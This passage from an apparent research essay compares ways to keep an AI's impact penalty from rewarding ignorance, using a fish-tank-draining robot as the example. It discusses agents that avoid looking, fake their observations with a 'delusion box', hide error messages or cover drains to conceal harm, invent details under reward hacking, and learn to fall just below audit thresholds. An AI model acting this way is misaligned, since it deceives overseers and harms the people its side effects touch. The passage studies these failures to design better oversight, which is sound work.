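Most of the other fixes avoid having to decide which inquiries an agent should have made. Some change how the penalty treats uncertainty, some check the facts part of the time, and others move the calculation out of the agent's reach. Researchers have published many of these fixes, but usually to solve other problems, such as agents tampering with their rewards. In those cases, applying the fix to an impact penalty is an inference.

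### Averaging the harm, or assuming the worst

The simplest fix is an expected-change penalty, which Naiff and Goel have published as an impact measure. Under this penalty, a robot gains nothing by leaving the vials unread, but it is again penalized for chaotic effects, such as redirecting a storm by opening a window.

A designer could try to limit this by using both belief-based formulas, though this combination is an inference, not a published proposal. The expected-change penalty would cover a short list of things worth checking, such as fish and medicines, and a belief-distance penalty would cover everything else. An AI would then get no penalty for opening the window if it can't tell where the storm will go, and a full penalty if it can. The drawback is that a robot would still get a penalty of zero for blindly shuffling something the designers left off the list by mistake, such as a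 lawyer's carefully ordered papers.

A harsher penalty would be based on the worst state that the agent can't rule out:

R = max over every s with b(s) > 0 of d(outcome from s if the agent acts, outcome from s if it does nothing)

In the fish tank example, draining without looking is now worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, leaving the tank alone is worth 0, and looking first is still worth 0.43, so the robot looks. But it would also look if the chance of fish were one in a million, and it would be willing to give up almost 0.5 to do so, even though that look is worth only half a millionth by the expected-harm standard.

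The worst-case penalty also stops the robot from draining any tank it can't look inside. If a hundred tanks are sealed and each has a 0.1 probability of containing fish, draining them all would gain 50 and do an expected harm of 10, but the robot drains none of them. The same happens if the robot has an ordinary camera that misses one fish in ten. A picture showing no fish still leaves a probability of about 0.01 that the tank contains some, so the penalty is still 1 and the robot never drains anything.

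Designers could tell the robot to ignore states with a probability below, say, 0.05. If the probability that a tank contained fish were 0.04, the robot would then drain it without looking and without penalty. In a thousand such tanks, it would kill the fish in about forty.

The closest published method is Zhang, Durfee and Singh's 2018 planner, which Saisubramanian and colleagues describe in their survey. The planner initially rules out changing any feature of its surroundings that people might not want changed. It deals with uncertainty about what people mind, not about what is in the tank, so extending it to hidden fish is an inference.

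### Paying the agent to find out

Another approach is to reward the agent for knowing things, or to penalise it for being unsure. Zamboni and colleagues penalised uncertainty in their exploring agents by subtracting a small multiple of the entropy of the agent's belief, which made them less prone to exploit their own uncertainty. The idea that the same term could correct an impact penalty is an inference from that result.

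Penalizing uncertainty can make the robot look before it drains the murky tank. Under the squared penalty alone, draining without looking is worth 0.49 and looking first is worth 0.43. The robot gives fish a probability of 0.1, and that belief has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If the designers subtract 0.15 for each bit of uncertainty that remains when the robot drains the tank, the value of draining without looking falls to about 0.42, so the robot looks first.

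But the robot is unsure about many other things. The order of a shuffled deck of cards has an entropy of about 226 bits, so a robot with a deck in the room would give up nearly 34 units of reward to learn the order, more than it earns by draining 67 tanks. Designers could apply the term only to the variables that matter, but they would then have to list those variables.

The timing of the term matters too. Suppose the designers apply it at every step and the tank is sealed. A robot that leaves the tank alone stays unsure whether it contains live fish, and loses 0.07 at each step. Draining the tank would end that uncertainty because any fish inside would die, so the term would eventually make killing them worthwhile.

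Rewards for knowledge can also lead an agent to deceive itself. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reviews Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's analysis of agents that can use a "delusion box", a program that replaces what they observe with whatever they choose. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations correctly uses the box, because it can easily predict observations it made up. An agent rewarded for seeing things it thought improbable does not use the box consistently, since the world may surprise it more than its own program does. But that agent has no particular reason to spare the fish, and Hibbard warns that it could do harm in pursuit of novelty.

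### Random audits

Designers can get most of the benefits of a true-state penalty without measuring the true state every time. Suppose an auditor checks a random fraction q of the robot's actions and the designers divide the penalty for any harm found by q. The average penalty is then

q × (harm / q) = harm

With q at 5%, the auditor checks one action in twenty and the designers multiply the penalty by 20. A robot that drains a murky tank without looking has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 probability of a penalty of 20, so its expected penalty is 0.1. Draining without looking is worth 0.4 and looking first is worth 0.43, so the robot looks. The robot can't lower the penalty by staying ignorant, and the designers don't have to work out what a look would have shown, which a reasonable-knowledge penalty would require.

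The idea comes from Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, published in 1968 and reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with the same time and resources. Catching offenders takes police and court time, so Becker asks how much of that time is worth spending and how many offences should go unpunished. If offenders care only about the average punishment, an enforcer can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each more severely. By that logic, the designers could audit one tank in a thousand and multiply the penalty by a thousand.

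An experiment with language models suggests that this goes wrong in training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers. The reward model took little compute to run but was imperfect, so the researchers used two larger graders to measure true quality. They audited a random share of answers, replacing the reward model's score with the true one and subtracting a fine if the reward model's score had been too high by more than a set tolerance. They then varied the audit probability, adjusting the fine to keep the product of the two constant.

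Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, which were barely better than none. Independent judge models chose the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often when the audit probability rose from 2% to 20%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency from that of severity, because audits also replaced an answer's inflated score with its true one, and this happened to a fifth of the answers at 20% but only a fiftieth at 2%. The audits measured the quality of answers, not side effects.

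Noise is probably another reason rare audits do badly. The penalty for draining a tank without looking has a standard deviation of 0.3 when the auditor checks every tank, and about 1.4 when it checks 5% of them. To measure the average penalty as precisely with 5% audits, the designers would need about 22 times as many drained tanks but only about a tenth more audits, since most of those tanks go unchecked. Random audits therefore work well if auditing takes a lot of effort and acting takes little. But if the robot learns on real tanks, the extra draining kills fish.

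The large multiplier can also fail if the training method caps the size of any single penalty. With a cap of 5 and an audit rate of 5%, draining without looking has an average penalty of 0.025. Draining without looking is then worth 0.475, so the robot stops looking.

The audits also have to be unpredictable. A robot that can tell which tanks the auditor will check can look into those and drain the rest without looking. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends some random sampling for this reason, along with audits triggered by suspicious events. Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the first grader scored it much higher than a second grader did. These worked no better per audit than random ones. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the threshold for an audit, which the researchers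 treat as an early sign that models learn to avoid a rule they can predict.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a more basic doubt, that fines may not deter an AI that doesn't value money. This is a problem for legal penalties, but a penalty subtracted from a training reward works differently. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies Becker's theory to AI, says an agent has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent thinks about rewards. This applies only to agents that are still learning. Auditing a robot after its training has ended can give its owners reason to retrain it or switch it off, but the audit alone won't make the robot more careful.

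Finally, somebody has to measure the harm, and in practice an audit covers only harms that people can recognise afterwards and trace to the agent. An auditor can find dead fish in a drain, if the robot hasn't removed them, but can't find out where a storm would otherwise have gone.

### Training in a simulator

In a simulator, the designers know the true state, so they can check every action. They can also rerun the simulation without the agent's action, which gives them the baseline that nobody can observe in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues compute their penalty this way, and Zamboni and colleagues recommend the same kind of training for exploring agents.

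The penalty then covers only what the simulator contains. If the simulated fish don't react to chlorine, a robot can refill every tank with tap water and never receive a penalty. How often fish appear in the simulator also matters. Looking into a murky tank is worthwhile only if the probability of fish is above 0.04, so if 3% of the simulated tanks contain fish, the robot learns to drain without looking. It then keeps doing so in a building where 10% of tanks contain fish.

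Saisubramanian and colleagues note that designers build simulators from the same incomplete knowledge that causes side effects. Designers might test a self-driving car thoroughly for collisions and never notice that it splashes pedestrians when it drives fast through puddles. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls standing in the road because they had no information that edging forward would scare the birds away, and the designers added that information later. Designers improve a simulator in the same way, after somebody has reported the problem.

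Software agents are an easier case because designers can give an agent a copy of a real computer and examine every file afterwards. Chen and colleagues' hidden tests work roughly this way. But the copy doesn't include people, so designers can't measure how a mistaken email would have affected those who read it.

### Basing the objective on a learned model

The remedy for fake diamonds that Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard is what he calls a model-based utility function. The agent first learns a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done. Its utility is then a function of the states in that model, averaged by their probabilities:

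u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states.

In a small example, he proves that an agent of this kind keeps watching the world. The environment has three hidden on-off variables, which follow a fixed sequence except for a 1% chance of a break at each step. The agent can observe two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace its observations with anything. It keeps watching because that lets it guess correctly 99% of the time, while if it replaced its observations, it would soon be right only half the time.

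The proof depends on the 1% chance of a break in the sequence. In a perfectly regular world, an agent that had learned the sequence could stop watching and still guess correctly. Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so there will always be more to observe. But the agent in his example also needs the hidden variable to earn its points. A robot that needs nothing from the fish for its task would look for them only if its utility function included their deaths.

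An impact penalty could use this design by measuring changes in the model's states, though Hibbard does not propose that. Because the formula averages over probabilities, the penalty would behave like an expected-change penalty. It would not reward ignorance, but it would bring back the problem of chaotic effects.

The larger drawback is that the agent's model has to be accurate. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. The designers also have to describe what they care about before they know what the model will look like, and the description has to match exactly one thing in it. "The fish in the tank" might match nothing if the model treats everything in murky water as dirt. Hibbard's evidence consists of proofs about toy worlds, not experiments with trained agents.

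### Estimators that the agent cannot alter

Designers can run the estimator behind the penalty on a separate computer, which stops the agent from gaining by installing a faulty estimator or switching to a cruder model of the world. But if the estimator uses only the robot's camera, the robot can still avoid looking into the tank, because it decides where to point the camera. The estimator therefore needs its own sensors, which will miss things.

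*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies training from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and the AI learns to do what they prefer. In the paper's model, the AI sees everything, but the human evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and judges by that.

They measure how far the evaluator overestimates and underestimates the AI's performance. On average,

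apparent score = true score + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose training produces the behaviour with the best apparent score, but another behaviour has the best true score. The trained behaviour looks better than the other but is worse, so its true score must be overestimated more, underestimated less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because the AI gains by looking better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the AI gives up real performance to prove that it has done well.

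An assistant that installs software illustrates both problems. The assistant can hide error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide its errors. In another version, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator distrusts a log with no messages, the assistant learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

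Something similar could happen at the murky tank if the separate estimator monitors the drain for dead fish. Suppose covering the drain lowers the robot's score by 0.01, and the estimator assigns a 0.02 probability to dead fish whenever the drain is covered. Covering the drain and draining blindly is then worth 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.47, more than the 0.43 from looking first. If the estimator assigned a probability of 0.1, this would be worth 0.39 and the robot would look first. So someone has to decide what probability of harm the estimator assigns when evidence is missing, and it has to be high enough to remove the incentive to hide evidence.

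Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the evaluator's limited view. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of the four toy settings where ordinary training went wrong, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. It requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and even then the feedback is sometimes ambiguous. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide its errors. They suggest combining a few laborious checks of everything with many easier partial ones, which is close to a random audit.

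The graders that Wang and colleagues used are also estimators that the trained models can't alter, but none of them checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before this training. Another rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead.

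The graders also failed to notice when a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, but they gave no extra reward for it, and the models didn't do it noticeably more after training. This suggests that, for an impact penalty, a sensor that only misses some harm is less dangerous than one that gives the AI a better score for hiding it.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* rejects a fixed overseer because the AI can learn to exploit its weaknesses, and instead lets the overseer adapt. An impact penalty that adapted in this way would lose some of the stability that made a separate estimator attractive, since the penalty for the same action could change during training.

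### Duties to watch and remember

Designers could also require certain observations. They could build the pump so that it won't start until the robot has photographed the tank, and won't keep running unless the robot watches the outlet. Applying such requirements to an impact penalty is an inference, but their effect is easy to see. Under the squared penalty, the robot preferred to drain the tank without looking. With the pump locked, it must either look first, for 0.43, or leave the tank alone, for 0.

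The duty to look applies even when looking isn't worthwhile. Suppose a building has a thousand tanks, each with a 0.001 probability of containing fish. Looking into all of them uses up 20 points. On average, it saves the fish in one tank, which is worth 0.5 points after subtracting the reward lost by not draining that tank. A designer can exempt such tanks, but only by deciding in advance which observations matter.

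The robot can also meet the duty without learning anything. If the penalty still depends on its beliefs, training may teach it to photograph the lid, or to take a good picture and ignore it. Auditors can check whether it photographed the lid by reading the record of what it did, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists such records among the things to inspect. It is much harder to detect that the robot ignored a good picture. Watching also doesn't help a robot that sees the tap water and the fish but doesn't know that chlorine kills fish.

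A related problem is that a robot could look into the tank to find the drain, see the fish, and delete the memory before it drains the water. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) describes an agent that cannot delete anything from its memory. Part of the agent's goal is hidden from it, and it loses utility for whatever it learns about that part. If it misbehaves, people will explain what it did wrong, and the explanation will reveal something about the hidden goal. So the agent should behave in ways they approve of.

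Garcia has not tested this design, and thinks it probably can't be tested until AI systems understand people better. The design still shows a problem that impact penalties could share. The agent could work out its hidden goal from the record of its own actions, but it chooses not to because it could never forget the answer and its utility would stay lower permanently. Similarly, if a robot is penalised for what it believes and can't forget the fish, it has another reason to avoid seeing them. Designers who prevent the robot from forgetting therefore also need to require it to look.

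### Asking people

When a robot can't find something out for itself, it can ask. The planner by Zhang, Durfee and Singh first looks for a plan that changes nothing people might mind, and carries it out without asking if it finds one. Otherwise, it asks about a small number of features, chosen to limit how badly it could do for lack of an answer, and then plans again. A 2020 extension works out whether some side effect is unavoidable, and stops the robot if so.

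Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the method doesn't suit an agent that should finish its task while keeping unavoidable harm small. If every road to a hospital has puddles, a car should slow down for pedestrians and keep going.

Questions also take people's time, and the answers can be late or biased. The person and the robot may describe the world differently. If the robot asks "May I drain this tank?", an owner who assumes it has already checked for fish may say yes. The robot should have asked whether there are fish in the tank, but it can ask that only if its model includes fish. An owner who doesn't know about the fish can't help with either question.

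In another method that the survey describes, people report side effects after they happen, and the agent receives a penalty in proportion to how serious they say the harm was. The agent may never observe the side effect itself, but it learns to predict the penalty and reduces it as far as it can without letting its task performance fall by more than a set amount. This depends on somebody noticing the harm, and the survey calls the method unsuitable for dangerous side effects because the task comes first.

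Sometimes changing the surroundings is easier than changing the robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. An owner who knows about the fish could move them to another tank before the robot arrives. This works even if the robot has no concept of a fish, but the owner must know what needs protecting and have somewhere else to put it.

### The fixes compared

| Fix | Failure it stops | Main cost | Status and evidence |
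|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-change penalty | Lowering the penalty by not looking | Penalises chaotic effects again | Published for impact; follows from Good's theorem |
| Worst-case penalty | Acting without looking | Excessive checking; no action where doubt remains | Inference; related planner published in 2018 |
| Reward for information, or penalty for uncertainty | Preferring to stay unsure | Needless inquiry; can reward destroying what is uncertain | Inference; uncertainty penalty worked in exploration tests |
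| Random audits of the true state | Gaining from ignorance or from a distorted estimator | Noisy penalties; needs an auditor who can measure harm | Inference; tested on language models' answers in 2026 |
| True-state penalty in a simulator | Gaining from ignorance during training | Misses whatever the simulator leaves out | Published and used in grid worlds |
| Model-based utility | Faking observations | Depends on a correct model that includes what matters | Published for self-deception; proofs in toy worlds |
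| Separate estimator | Altering the estimator | Can reward hiding harm or excessive reporting | Inference; theory and experiments show the effect of blind spots |
| Monitoring duties and permanent memory | Not watching, or forgetting | Needless checks; no help if the agent doesn't understand what it sees | Inference; untested memory design published in 2024 |
| Asking people | Acting on doubts that a person could settle | People's time; misses effects nobody thinks to ask about | Published for unclear preferences; inference for hidden facts |
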